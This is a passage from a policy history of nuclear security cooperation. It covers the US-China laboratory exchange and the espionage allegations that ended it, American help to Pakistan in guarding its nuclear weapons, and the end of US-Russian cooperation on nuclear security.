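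Work so far has consisted of temporary repairs and early engineering. In April 2026 Ukraine and the EBRD agreed to spend €30 million on a first stage. The main repairs should start in 2028 and need to be finished by 2030, at a cost of roughly €500 million. At a conference in Paris on 9 November 2026, 14 countries and organisations pledged €303 million, according to EBRD (2026). That leaves a gap of about €200 million, and the bank does not expect Russia to contribute.

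## American and Chinese weapons laboratories, and the espionage allegations that ended their exchange

The American weapons laboratories began a formal exchange with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s, while their work with Russia was growing quickly. It covered mainly the guarding of nuclear material and the verification of arms control treaties. The exchange ended in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs. It had involved only a small number of scientists, and American officials had supervised it far more closely than the work in Russia.

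### China asks for locks

In 1982 Harold Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. He went as a private citizen, but he had described a prototype permissive action link (PAL) in 1961 and had later run Los Alamos. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew came home with a Chinese request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

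This was a weak reason, because the treaty's ban on assistance does not cover help to China or the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states. The law on restricted data was a better reason to withhold details of the newest locks. There was also a risk that Chinese engineers would learn how to defeat American locks. But neither concern applied to a general description like the one the Kennedy administration had given Moscow twenty years earlier, which Washington could also have offered Beijing.

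The request came seven years before the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, so the unrest can't have prompted it. The crisis did make control of the weapons more urgent, because a coded lock is most useful to a government when it is unsure which units will obey. In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in discussing warhead safety and security.

That year, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation of its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield, and the Chinese warheads did not appear to meet that standard. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are harder to set off by accident. A PAL would have fixed neither problem. The Americans guessed,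 without proof, that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

The US government never gave a clear answer on whether to discuss Chinese warheads. Hecker recommended weapon safety as one of four subjects for an exchange. The State Department approved a narrower programme on arms control and nonproliferation, but allowed for adding topics case by case. The laboratories hoped to raise warhead safety again once the two sides trusted each other more, but the exchange ended before they could.

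### Visitors who collected intelligence

China had its own reason for caution, because some of the American visitors were intelligence specialists. Even Agnew, with his hosts' permission, took pieces of rock core from the Lop Nur test site for Los Alamos to analyse. American seismologists needed to know about the rock there to judge the size of tests, as they did in Kazakhstan.

In 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories. Two were Los Alamos weapons scientists, and the other three had links to foreign intelligence analysis. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew this and let them in anyway. One of the three, Danny Stillman, had made nine trips by 1999. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reported that Stillman collected the names of more than 2,000 Chinese weapons scientists, photographed nuclear facilities and recorded histories of the programme from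 the people who had run it. The US government then blocked publication of Stillman's memoir.

According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, Stillman thought the Chinese were this open because they wanted to deter the United States by showing what they had, extract knowledge from their visitors, and gain a geopolitical advantage. Hecker thinks they mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories worked, including how they trained young scientists and checked computer codes against experiments. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which runs the weapons programme, later set up its own graduate school and built research facilities much like the American ones. If Hecker is right, the most useful thing the Chinese learned was unclassified, and escorts and badges could not have protected it. But the Chinese could also have learned it from published work and from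 scientists returning from American universities.

*How China Practices and Thinks about Nuclear Transparency*, a chapter by Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains why Chinese officials are so reluctant to open up. It sets out a common Chinese argument that openness favours the stronger side. The United States has so many weapons that it could publish the exact number without weakening its deterrent. But if China revealed how many weapons it had and where they were, an enemy would have a better chance of destroying them all in a first strike.

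The laboratories met the same concern that Wu raised about openness in general. In 1996 the Americans proposed that the two countries jointly study seismic signals from mining explosions, to help verify a ban on nuclear tests. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing information that foreigners could use to work out the yields of past tests. China had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so an outsider could have learned more about its arsenal from each yield.

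### An exchange under close supervision

In February 1994 six senior figures from the Chinese nuclear programme toured Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site because Americans had seen Lop Nur. The Energy Department refused.

That October, Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters in Mianyang. Their hosts said China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its weapons safer before it signed a test ban. The academy carried out one of these tests the same week without telling its guests. Hecker now cites a 2025 book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, who found that this test was meant to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. A later test, in July 1996, did demonstrate insensitive explosives, so the hosts' explanation was partly true.

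The directors of the American laboratories formally proposed an exchange in January 1995, and the Chinese academy accepted. Each country paid its own costs, whereas in Russia the Americans had paid for much of the work. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, put the American effort at its peak at the equivalent of two full-time scientists in each of the three laboratories. They also describe the controls:

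- Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies approved every subject in advance.
- A committee with one member from each laboratory planned the work and dealt with the Chinese on behalf of all three.
- Counterintelligence officers checked Chinese visitors' backgrounds and briefed American scientists before and after their trips.
- The US embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit to China.

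American delegations travelled as a group with their own interpreters, and members spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at a laboratory director's office.

Hecker found the bureaucracy stifling. He had wanted direct contact between scientists, as in Russia, but lost the close ties he had built with Chinese weapons designers. Hu Side, who headed the academy in 1994, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The approved topics therefore had little to do with the daily work of the people who designed and maintained Chinese warheads.

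Workshops began in fiscal year 1996. At one in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how they helped their government decide which nuclear technology should not be exported. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, too soon for the workshop to have caused them, but the workshop reached people who could help apply them. Prindle quotes one academy representative who wanted a similar role for his own institution because "the government has to listen to us." Washington cared about China's export controls because it suspected Chinese organisations of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme.

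The largest project was a demonstration of material protection, control and accounting, which opened on 21 July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing. The two sides set up a storage room containing nuclear material. The Chinese provided instruments for measuring the material without opening its container. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The aim was to show officials and plant managers how these parts work together.

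The Americans had used the model system at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in much the same way. In China, the two sides got only as far as drawing up a preliminary schedule for using one technique at a fuel plant. By late 1998, they were also planning seismic work with the test institute that had turned them down two years earlier.

### The Cox Committee's allegations

The House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, began in June 1998 by investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It added the weapons laboratories in October, only about two months before its deadline. The public version of its report, released on 25 May 1999, was about 900 pages long. Johnston and colleagues counted 35 pages on nuclear weapons, containing 13 of the report's 1,886 references.

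In those 35 pages, the committee alleged that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. It expected China to use this information in its next generation of weapons. It also wrote that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards.

The committee's criticism of the exchange was less specific. It thought visits and conferences gave Chinese scientists a chance to meet Americans outside official sessions and choose whom to target. It also accused the Chinese scientists of misleading the Americans about their aims, and the undisclosed test of October 1994 gives that charge some support. The committee complained, too, that the government had never properly compared the risks of such contacts with the benefits.

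The main public evidence of theft came from a Chinese man who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with classified Chinese papers. The papers included information on the W-88, a compact warhead for American submarine missiles. Johnston and colleagues point out that nobody had made clear where he came from or who had sent him. If the papers contained secrets, they showed that China had obtained classified information, but not where it had leaked.

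### What the evidence showed

In 1999, a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence and found that China had obtained classified American warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88. The panel thought this information had probably sped up Chinese weapons work by showing designers which approaches to concentrate on. It also thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones, and it saw no sign that China had yet applied the information to the missiles it had deployed.

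Such hints can be valuable, as with negative guidance to France, so the panel's finding was serious even if China had stolen no blueprint. Johnston and colleagues argued that China could not have used stolen information to field a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. But China tested nuclear weapons until July 1996, and Hecker, relying on Zhang's research, believes it used those tests to develop lighter and safer designs of its own.

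The committee also had good support for its complaint that security was lax. Its Republican and Democratic members agreed on this unanimously, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Preventing Nuclear Espionage* (1999). A presidential advisory board under the former senator Warren Rudman also found a dismal security record, and Congress created a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department to run the weapons programme.

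The case against the exchange itself was much weaker. The committee gave no evidence that any secret had passed through it, and the W-88 document reached the CIA in 1995, before the workshops had properly begun. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out as a source, since Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in the 1980s. The Jeremiah panel counted contact with foreign scientists among China's possible sources of information, along with spying, publications, leaks and its own research, but couldn't say how much each had contributed.

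The strongest defence of the exchange came from Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who wrote the chapter on it for Johnston and colleagues. He insisted that the discussions never came close to anything useful for Chinese weapons. The list of approved topics makes this believable, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had worked on the exchange himself. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, was another contributor, and Cox's office published a reply to his criticism.

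Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not tried to weigh the costs of scientific contacts against their benefits. The committee wanted the government to do this, and so did the Jeremiah panel, which thought the contacts might be valuable for weapon safety and command and control. The political reaction made such a study difficult. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public, Chinese institutions started to postpone joint work and cancel visits. A senior Chinese diplomat withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought his presence would make tensions worse. American agencies and Congress also strongly discouraged further contact.

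### The case against Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee.

Nine months later, prosecutors indicted Lee for moving large amounts of restricted information to a computer that others could easily get into. They never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail by arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance. The case collapsed in 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge apologised and released him. The *New York Times* admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

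Hecker, who had been Lee's director, considers Lee's security violations egregious and thinks the plea understated them. But nobody has proved that Lee gave anything to China or that the W-88 information came from Los Alamos. The charges against Lee were also unrelated to the exchange.

### Cooperation after 1999

Linton Brooks, who ran the new weapons agency, wrote to China in late 2003 to propose resuming the laboratory exchange. General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the Chinese weapons programme, wanted a second letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks's colleagues in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", and he gave up in 2006 after several attempts.

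Qian had personal reasons to insist. Hu told Hecker that many Chinese people had believed the Cox Committee, and that the scientists who built China's weapons had been ridiculed as thieves. American politicians had meant to expose a security failure at home, but they had also humiliated the Chinese officials whose consent any new exchange would require.

Work with China's civilian institutions did resume. The laboratories helped protect 11 facilities holding radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security centre, which opened in Beijing on 18 March 2016. It trains people from China and the wider region in guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Hecker believes that military sites benefited too, because civilian specialists passed on what they had learned. But he admits that the Americans don't know how much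 the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

In 2014, Zhang called for the laboratory exchange to resume, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchange did not resume, although Hecker, by then at Stanford University, ran workshops with Chinese weapons analysts on nuclear terrorism and North Korea.

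China's weapons scientists also began working with the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and a letter from the head of the Chinese academy shows that they were still cooperating in 2020. Hecker found that this work dealt mostly with science relevant to weapons and hardly at all with guarding nuclear material. When the American and Chinese governments ended their exchange, China's weapons designers lost the partner that cared most about security but could still work with the Russians.

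China's arsenal has since grown from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025, according to estimates used in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). Its missile submarines have reportedly begun continuous patrols. Crews on such patrols carry warheads at sea, so the question of control that China raised with Agnew is probably more important now than in 1982.

Yet there is almost no official channel for discussing it. The Pentagon stopped funding semi-official nuclear dialogues with China in 2019. Some in-person meetings resumed after the pandemic, but in July 2026 Hecker described military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Committee's work.

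Wu thinks China should start to treat preventing nuclear war as an interest it shares with the United States. He doubts Chinese strategists will do so until they are confident their weapons could survive a first strike. He wants Washington to limit its forces and accept that each country is vulnerable to the other, but American strategists are discussing more warheads and a larger missile defence.

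## Helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons

Between 2001 and 2007 the United States secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons and materials. It supplied equipment and training but held back permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that China had asked for in 1982. Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American officials had to worry both about rewarding it and about what might happen if they did nothing.

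### From the tests to September 2001

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six tests at the end of the month. The United States imposed sanctions. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), the *New York Times* article that revealed the programme, reports that the Clinton administration also debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan. But the administration still hoped to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and helping to guard them would have suggested that it had accepted them.

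In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government. Nobody died, but in *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (Defense News, 1999), Carnegie Endowment researcher Todd Sechser warned that factions in a future coup might fight over the warheads. A Pakistani newspaper had reported that the prime minister held final authority to launch, but Sechser argued that this authority was symbolic without coded locks.

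In August 2001, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist, spent several days with Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Mahmood had designed the reactor that was to make plutonium for Pakistan's bombs. Sanger (2009) writes in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* that there is little doubt the two men discussed nuclear weapons, though American intelligence on the meeting was vague. After the attacks of 11 September, American officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistani warheads once the United States invaded Afghanistan.

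Musharraf's government worried that the United States might attack its nuclear sites if it refused to help against the Taliban. He reportedly had the arsenal moved to at least six new secret locations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Pakistan began accepting American help with guarding its weapons at about the time it was hiding them from American forces.

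### What the money bought

The Energy and State departments designed the programme and based much of it on their work in Russia. Much of the money went on fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left secure areas. Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. Pakistani staff trained in the United States, where their lessons included storing warheads apart from their triggers and missiles. A training centre in Pakistan was supposed to open in 2007 but was far from finished that November.

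The United States spent about $17 million a year on the programme, compared with an average of $425 million a year on Cooperative Threat Reduction in its first twelve years. The gap is less striking given that Pakistan's arsenal was far smaller than Russia's. The programme received slightly less than one per cent of the roughly $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan after September 2001, most of which paid for counterterrorism.

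The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, adds that the aid included "best practices and technical measures" against unauthorised or accidental use. This probably means advice on procedures and general principles rather than the locks (PALs) that the United States refused to share, since Sanger and Broad's sources were clear that Pakistan received none.

Sanger and Broad's newspaper, the New York Times, knew the details for more than three years but withheld the story at the White House's request. By late 2006, Khalid Kidwai, the Pakistani general in charge, was himself acknowledging "international" help.

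### The quarrel over the treaty

The Bush administration considered offering Pakistan PALs just before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, flew to Islamabad after the September 11th attacks. Many of the government's nuclear experts supported the idea because they thought few arsenals were as vulnerable to terrorists as Pakistan's. State Department officials ruled, as they had in 1998, that a transfer would break both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law.

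The treaty's ban on assistance applied to help for Pakistan but not for China. Sechser reported, however, that some legal scholars said the treaty bans help with producing weapons but does not expressly forbid help with safeguarding existing ones. On this reading, providing a lock would at most violate the spirit of the treaty.

The weak point in that argument is the word "existing", because Pakistan was still building warheads and its engineers would have put any lock they received into new ones too. But a warhead explodes just as well without a lock, so it is a stretch to say that supplying a lock helps to make the weapon. The lawyers concluded that even protective gear for the weapons programme would be illegal, yet the administration then paid for fences, detectors and helicopters. Sanger and Broad do not explain how officials reconciled this spending with the legal advice.

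Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had brought back China's request, dismissed the lawyers' objections. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the *Times*, and he named Iran as a possible member. The Bush administration had given up hope of disarming Pakistan, so withholding locks could no longer serve that purpose. But defenders of the treaty feared that a standing promise of the kind Agnew suggested, to help every new nuclear state, would remove one of the drawbacks of becoming one.

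Some officials also objected that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Sechser had suggested a way around this in 1999, proposing that Washington consider declassifying early versions of its safety devices for India and Pakistan to use. Publishing an early design would have revealed little about modern American warheads and looked less like aid to one country. Neither administration seems to have tried this, which looks like a missed opportunity because Kennedy's officials had done something similar for the Soviet Union at almost no cost.

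### The fear of an off switch

Pakistan might well have rejected the locks. Its officers suspected that any American device inside their warheads could hide a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable the weapons. Sanger thinks they would "undoubtedly" have been right, but he offers no evidence.

The suspicion was still reasonable. The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to remove Pakistan's weapons if the government lost control of them (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*). A force sent to do that would want to know where the warheads were and how to make them safe. Advice on fitting a lock would bear on how to make them safe, even if the lock itself contained nothing hidden.

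Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who once worked on arms control for Pakistan's nuclear command, recalls that the Americans wanted design details while the Pakistanis wanted only the general idea. The Americans needed to know the warhead's layout to advise on fitting a lock, and Pakistan had good reason to keep it secret. Explaining the general idea would not have required Pakistan to reveal any secrets.

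When *Newsweek* asked Musharraf in January 2008 about further American help, he replied, "Nobody should tell us what to do" (quoted in McDermott 2009, *PALs for Pals*).

### Locks and guards of Pakistan's own

Kidwai told Sanger that he had solved the problem by having Pakistani engineers develop their own locks, which Sanger calls "Pak-PALs", and that these were just as safe as the American version. Nobody would tell Sanger whether the United States had helped with the design, so he could only guess whether American scientists had used negative guidance, as they had with France.

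In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Khan (2019) is more cautious than Kidwai. He thinks Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes built in at assembly, but that Pakistan is unlikely to have control technology comparable to that of the Cold War superpowers. No outsider has tested the locks. It is reasonable to believe that they exist but to doubt that they match a modern American PAL.

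The Strategic Plans Division, which Kidwai ran, holds the codes. It began work in early 1999, before the coup and well before the American programme, and it handles almost everything nuclear in Pakistan, from budgets to the movement of warheads. Formally it serves the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and commanders that the prime minister chairs. In practice, Khan writes, the military has controlled the nuclear programme since 1977. Locks give power to whoever holds the codes, which in Pakistan was an army general's staff, so they did not strengthen civilian authority over the weapons in the way Sechser had hoped.

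The Division's other reforms dealt with people. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and fences and coded locks would not have stopped him. Kidwai estimated that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex and that some 2,000 of them had "critical knowledge". Kidwai's staff began to monitor employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and contacts with extremists. A 2010 law set prison terms of up to 25 years for leaking secrets, and the Division's security and intelligence branches grew to more than 25,000 people. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, pointed out that no vetting system is entirely reliable, and screening that missed even 1% of the 2,000 would wrongly clear 20 people.

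Pakistan also kept its warheads in pieces. Samar Mubarakmand, a senior weapons scientist, said in 2013 that each warhead was stored as three or four parts in separate locations. Storing them this way meant that a thief could not steal a working bomb, and it made an accidental detonation very unlikely. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a core of bomb material may be easier to steal than a whole warhead, and that more sites give thieves more places to try.

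### What Washington could check

Kidwai took the money and sent progress reports, but he turned away American auditors who asked to see how he had spent it. Pakistan did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much bomb material it was making. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official told Sanger and Broad.

In Russia, the laboratories had visited many buildings and accepted photographs and signed statements for those they could not enter. Musharraf said in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts some insight into its command system and site security. But in May of that year Admiral Michael Mullen, the top American military officer, told the Senate that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal.

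American officials still expressed confidence in the arsenal's security. Two intelligence assessments in November 2007 found the weapons safe under the conditions at the time. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis, 2010) also credited American help with making the arsenal "largely safe and secure during peacetime". The help probably contributed, since detectors and trained guards are useful whoever pays for them. But Pakistan had its own strong reasons to guard its weapons, and without audits nobody can separate the effect of the American equipment from that of the Division's own work.

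Americans worried more about the laboratories than about the warheads. A plant that enriches uranium always has some material stuck in its pipes, so a manager could under-report output without an outsider noticing. Americans had less access to the laboratories than they wanted, including the one named after A. Q. Khan.

Pervez Hoodbhoy, a physicist in Islamabad, distrusted the assurances for a broader reason. In *“Trust Us” Is Not Enough in Pakistan*, a letter published by the Arms Control Association, he pointed out that the state had failed to protect its constitution from coups or its leading politicians from assassins. Gary Samore, a White House adviser, had a similar concern in 2011. He thought Pakistan's security programmes were good but feared they might break down if Pakistani society did.

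### Weapons meant for the front

In 2008 a senior Bush administration official told Sanger that one of his two main worries was "when they move the weapons". He feared that a terrorist group might provoke a crisis with India so that the army would send small warheads towards the front, where they would be easier to seize. Ejaz Haider, a Pakistani commentator, replied to Sanger that this was Cold War thinking, because Pakistan relied mainly on ballistic missiles, not low-yield battlefield weapons.

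In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. Kidwai said it was a response to Indian plans for a quick conventional invasion, often called "Cold Start". A missile with so short a range has to be near the fighting to be of any use. Khan sets out three choices for a commander in a crisis:

1. Send out complete weapons and give officers in the field some authority to use them if communications fail. The missiles will probably work, but the risk of an unauthorised launch goes up.
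2. Send out the parts separately and assemble them on orders. This is safer, but the weapons may not be ready in time.
3. Leave everything in storage. This is the most stable choice, but it weakens the threat that the missiles exist to make.

Khan thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to rely on the second, and that if an Indian army were advancing, making sure the weapons worked would probably matter more than keeping them under control. Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority would keep central control throughout. Rose Gottemoeller, by then an under secretary of state, told the Senate in 2016 that battlefield weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed.

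There is little evidence that better security made the generals bold enough to plan for forward use, as the readiness objection would suggest. India's plans and its larger army are enough to explain why Pakistan built the Nasr, and the American equipment protected storage sites, which would not reassure anyone about a launcher in a field. Pakistan's own locks are more likely to have influenced the plans, because a promise of central control over scattered missiles is more believable if the missiles need a code.

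### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen attacked Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded with missile strikes on Pakistan, and from 7 to 10 May the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. Kristensen and colleagues used Pakistani repair contracts to identify the bases India had damaged. These bases included Nur Khan, near the Strategic Plans Division's headquarters, and Sargodha, an air base that analysts had earlier linked to nuclear missions. Local videos suggested at least one explosion in the nearby Kirana Hills, where underground entrances may be used for handling missiles and weapons. An Indian air marshal said the air force had not targeted the site and did not know what was there.

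Early reports said that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, which many would have taken as a nuclear warning. The defence minister then denied that the meeting had taken place, and *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani account of the crisis, also says there was no meeting (Akhtar, 2026). The US Defense Intelligence Agency, using information up to 11 May, judged that Pakistan was maintaining the security of its nuclear materials and its command and control (The Express Tribune, 2025).

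Nobody is known to have lost control of a weapon during those four days, which offers some reassurance about Pakistan's system. But the fighting was a limited test because it was short and India did not invade, so the army had no reason to send the Nasr forward. It is not publicly known whether Pakistan moved any warheads.

Pakistan's arsenal has grown from an estimated 110–130 warheads in 2016 to about 170, the figure the Congressional Research Service (2026) still used this March. Kristensen and colleagues think it could reach around 200 by the late 2020s. Akhtar warns that India is making cross-border force routine while expecting Pakistan to hold back. If she is right, Pakistani commanders will have more reason in the next crisis to take warheads out of storage, where they are safest from theft but easiest for India to hit.

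## How American and Russian nuclear security work ended

American auditors never got to see how Pakistan had spent their government's money, but Russia eventually gave Americans much more access. According to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth, 2015), Russia let American experts into nearly all its permanent storage sites for nuclear weapons and most of the buildings that held bomb material.

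Russia withdrew that access in two main steps. It ended the work with its Ministry of Defence in June 2013. In December 2014 it ended most of the work with Rosatom, the state corporation that runs its civilian nuclear industry and its weapons plants. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, so the conflict over Ukraine can explain only the second step.

### The umbrella agreement lapses

The umbrella agreement of 1992, the legal basis for Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), was due to expire in June 2013. In July 2012 the Obama administration opened talks on extending it. Senator Lugar, who visited Russia that August, said the American draft was virtually identical to the existing text. He expected trouble over liability, but thought Russian officials wanted to amend the programme, not end it.

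On 10 October 2012 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the Americans knew that Russia did not want another extension. Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* reports that his ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework". Ryabkov also said that Russia's finances were now "substantially bigger" and that the country wanted "peer-to-peer collaboration", according to The Moscow Times (2012). Relations were already bad. Vladimir Putin had returned as president that year convinced that Washington was trying to undermine him, and his government had just expelled the American aid agency.

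The two governments signed a replacement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. They attached it to a 2003 agreement under which several countries helped Russia with nuclear waste. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the agencies responsible for the work included Rosatom, but not the Ministry of Defence or the ministry that handled chemical weapons. American help with destroying missiles and guarding warhead stores and warhead trains therefore stopped. The State Department called the new arrangement a continuation in a different form. Thomas Moore, a former aide to Lugar, said the joint effort "was going to end sometime, and now it has", which was true of the work at military sites.

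In September 2013, the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Rosatom, Sergei Kirienko, signed a research agreement in Vienna. It covered reactors, nonproliferation, basic science and the defence of the Earth from asteroids. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States, Russia Sign Agreement to Further Research and Development Collaboration* (2013) describes the two countries as equal partners, each paying its own costs. The agreement would have let Russian scientists visit Los Alamos and Americans visit the birthplace of the Soviet bomb, according to The New York Times' *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Stalls as Tensions Over Ukraine Rise* (2014). It was signed six months before Russia annexed Crimea, and was close to what the Russian laboratories had been requesting for years.

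### From Crimea to the notice of December 2014

In March 2014 the United States suspended its working group with Russia on nuclear energy and security. Early in April it told Rosatom that it was suspending cooperation on nuclear energy. The Energy Department stopped Russian scientists from visiting its laboratories and barred its own scientists from travelling to Russia. Interfax's *U.S. Energy Dept shuts out Russian physicists* (2014) lists the exceptions, which included nuclear security.

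Washington wanted to continue its nuclear security work with Rosatom. That work had stopped for nearly a year while the two sides renegotiated contracts and access under a new agreement, and it restarted only in spring 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reviewing, Not Halting, Russia Work* reported that American delegations had made at least two major visits to Moscow in recent weeks. The only cut by then was a laser system for training Russian guards in mock battles, which the Energy Department agreed to withhold after eighteen House Republicans objected that soldiers could use it too.

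Russia started to withdraw in October, when it told the Americans that it would not help prepare the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting of world leaders in the United States. One of its complaints was that past hosts would get a bigger role in the preparations than other countries. On 16 December, the two sides signed a three-page document in Moscow recording that Russia would take no more American help in protecting its largest stocks of bomb material. The *Boston Globe* revealed the document a month later, in an article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015).

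Rosatom and the Americans had planned to continue many of their projects until 2018. Arms Control Today (2015) reports that they left security upgrades unfinished at eight Rosatom sites. They also stopped working together to maintain earlier upgrades, and the United States stopped paying for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports and border crossings.

### The suspensions of 2016

Russia formally completed the break in October 2016, with three decisions in three days. On 3 October, Putin suspended a 2000 agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. He cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its "inability" to fulfil its own obligations, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016). Hecker (2016) was most worried by Putin's conditions for resuming cooperation, which included a smaller NATO military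 presence in the alliance's newer member countries.

The next day the Russian government ordered an end to a 2010 agreement on converting research reactors to fuel unsuitable for bombs. On 5 October it suspended the research agreement that Moniz and Kirienko had signed. Russia argued that the United States had already violated it by halting nuclear energy cooperation in 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation*.

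These two orders changed little in practice. The studies under the reactor agreement were largely complete, and the joint group that ran them had not met since 2014. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion* (2016) notes that Russia suspended the research agreement rather than cancelling it so that it could resume the work if relations improved.

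### Which causes came before Crimea

All the usual explanations except Ukraine have roots well before 2014.

| Explanation | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Resentment at receiving aid | 1992: Mikhailov insists that Russia needs no help |
| Access to Russian sites | 1997: a dispute stops work at the warhead assembly plants |
| Suspicion in the security service | By 1997: growing concern at the number of American visitors |
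| Limits set by Congress | Early 2000s: conditions in American law hold up funds |
| Liability for accidents | Early 2000s: disputes cause two joint programmes to lapse |
| Russia's recovered budget | Late 2000s: cooperation slows as the economy stabilises |
| Ukraine | March 2014 |

Matthew Bunn, who worked on the policy in the Clinton White House, describes the access dispute in a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021). In 1997 new managers at the Energy Department stopped accepting photographs and written assurances from the most sensitive sites and refused to fund any project that Americans could not visit. Russian experts who had vouched for the Americans to Russia's security service felt betrayed, and the work at the plants that assemble warheads never resumed. The same year the Pentagon agreed to supply fencing and alarms for 50 weapon sites, but much of the equipment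 sat in warehouses for years while the two sides argued over access.

The Pentagon and the Russian military did find a way around the problem at the weapon stores. They kept a camera in a box under joint seal, some distance from the store. For an audit, they opened the box and gave the camera to a Russian officer, who photographed the new fence for the Americans to examine later. Inside buildings that Americans could not enter, the Russians photographed the equipment next to a unique object that the Americans had just handed them, which proved that the picture was new.

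This protected secrets, but it also meant that Russian officers had to prove to foreigners that they had put up a fence. The security service thought the Americans were using their visits to gather intelligence. That fear was reasonable, since American intelligence specialists had done this on visits to Chinese weapons laboratories.

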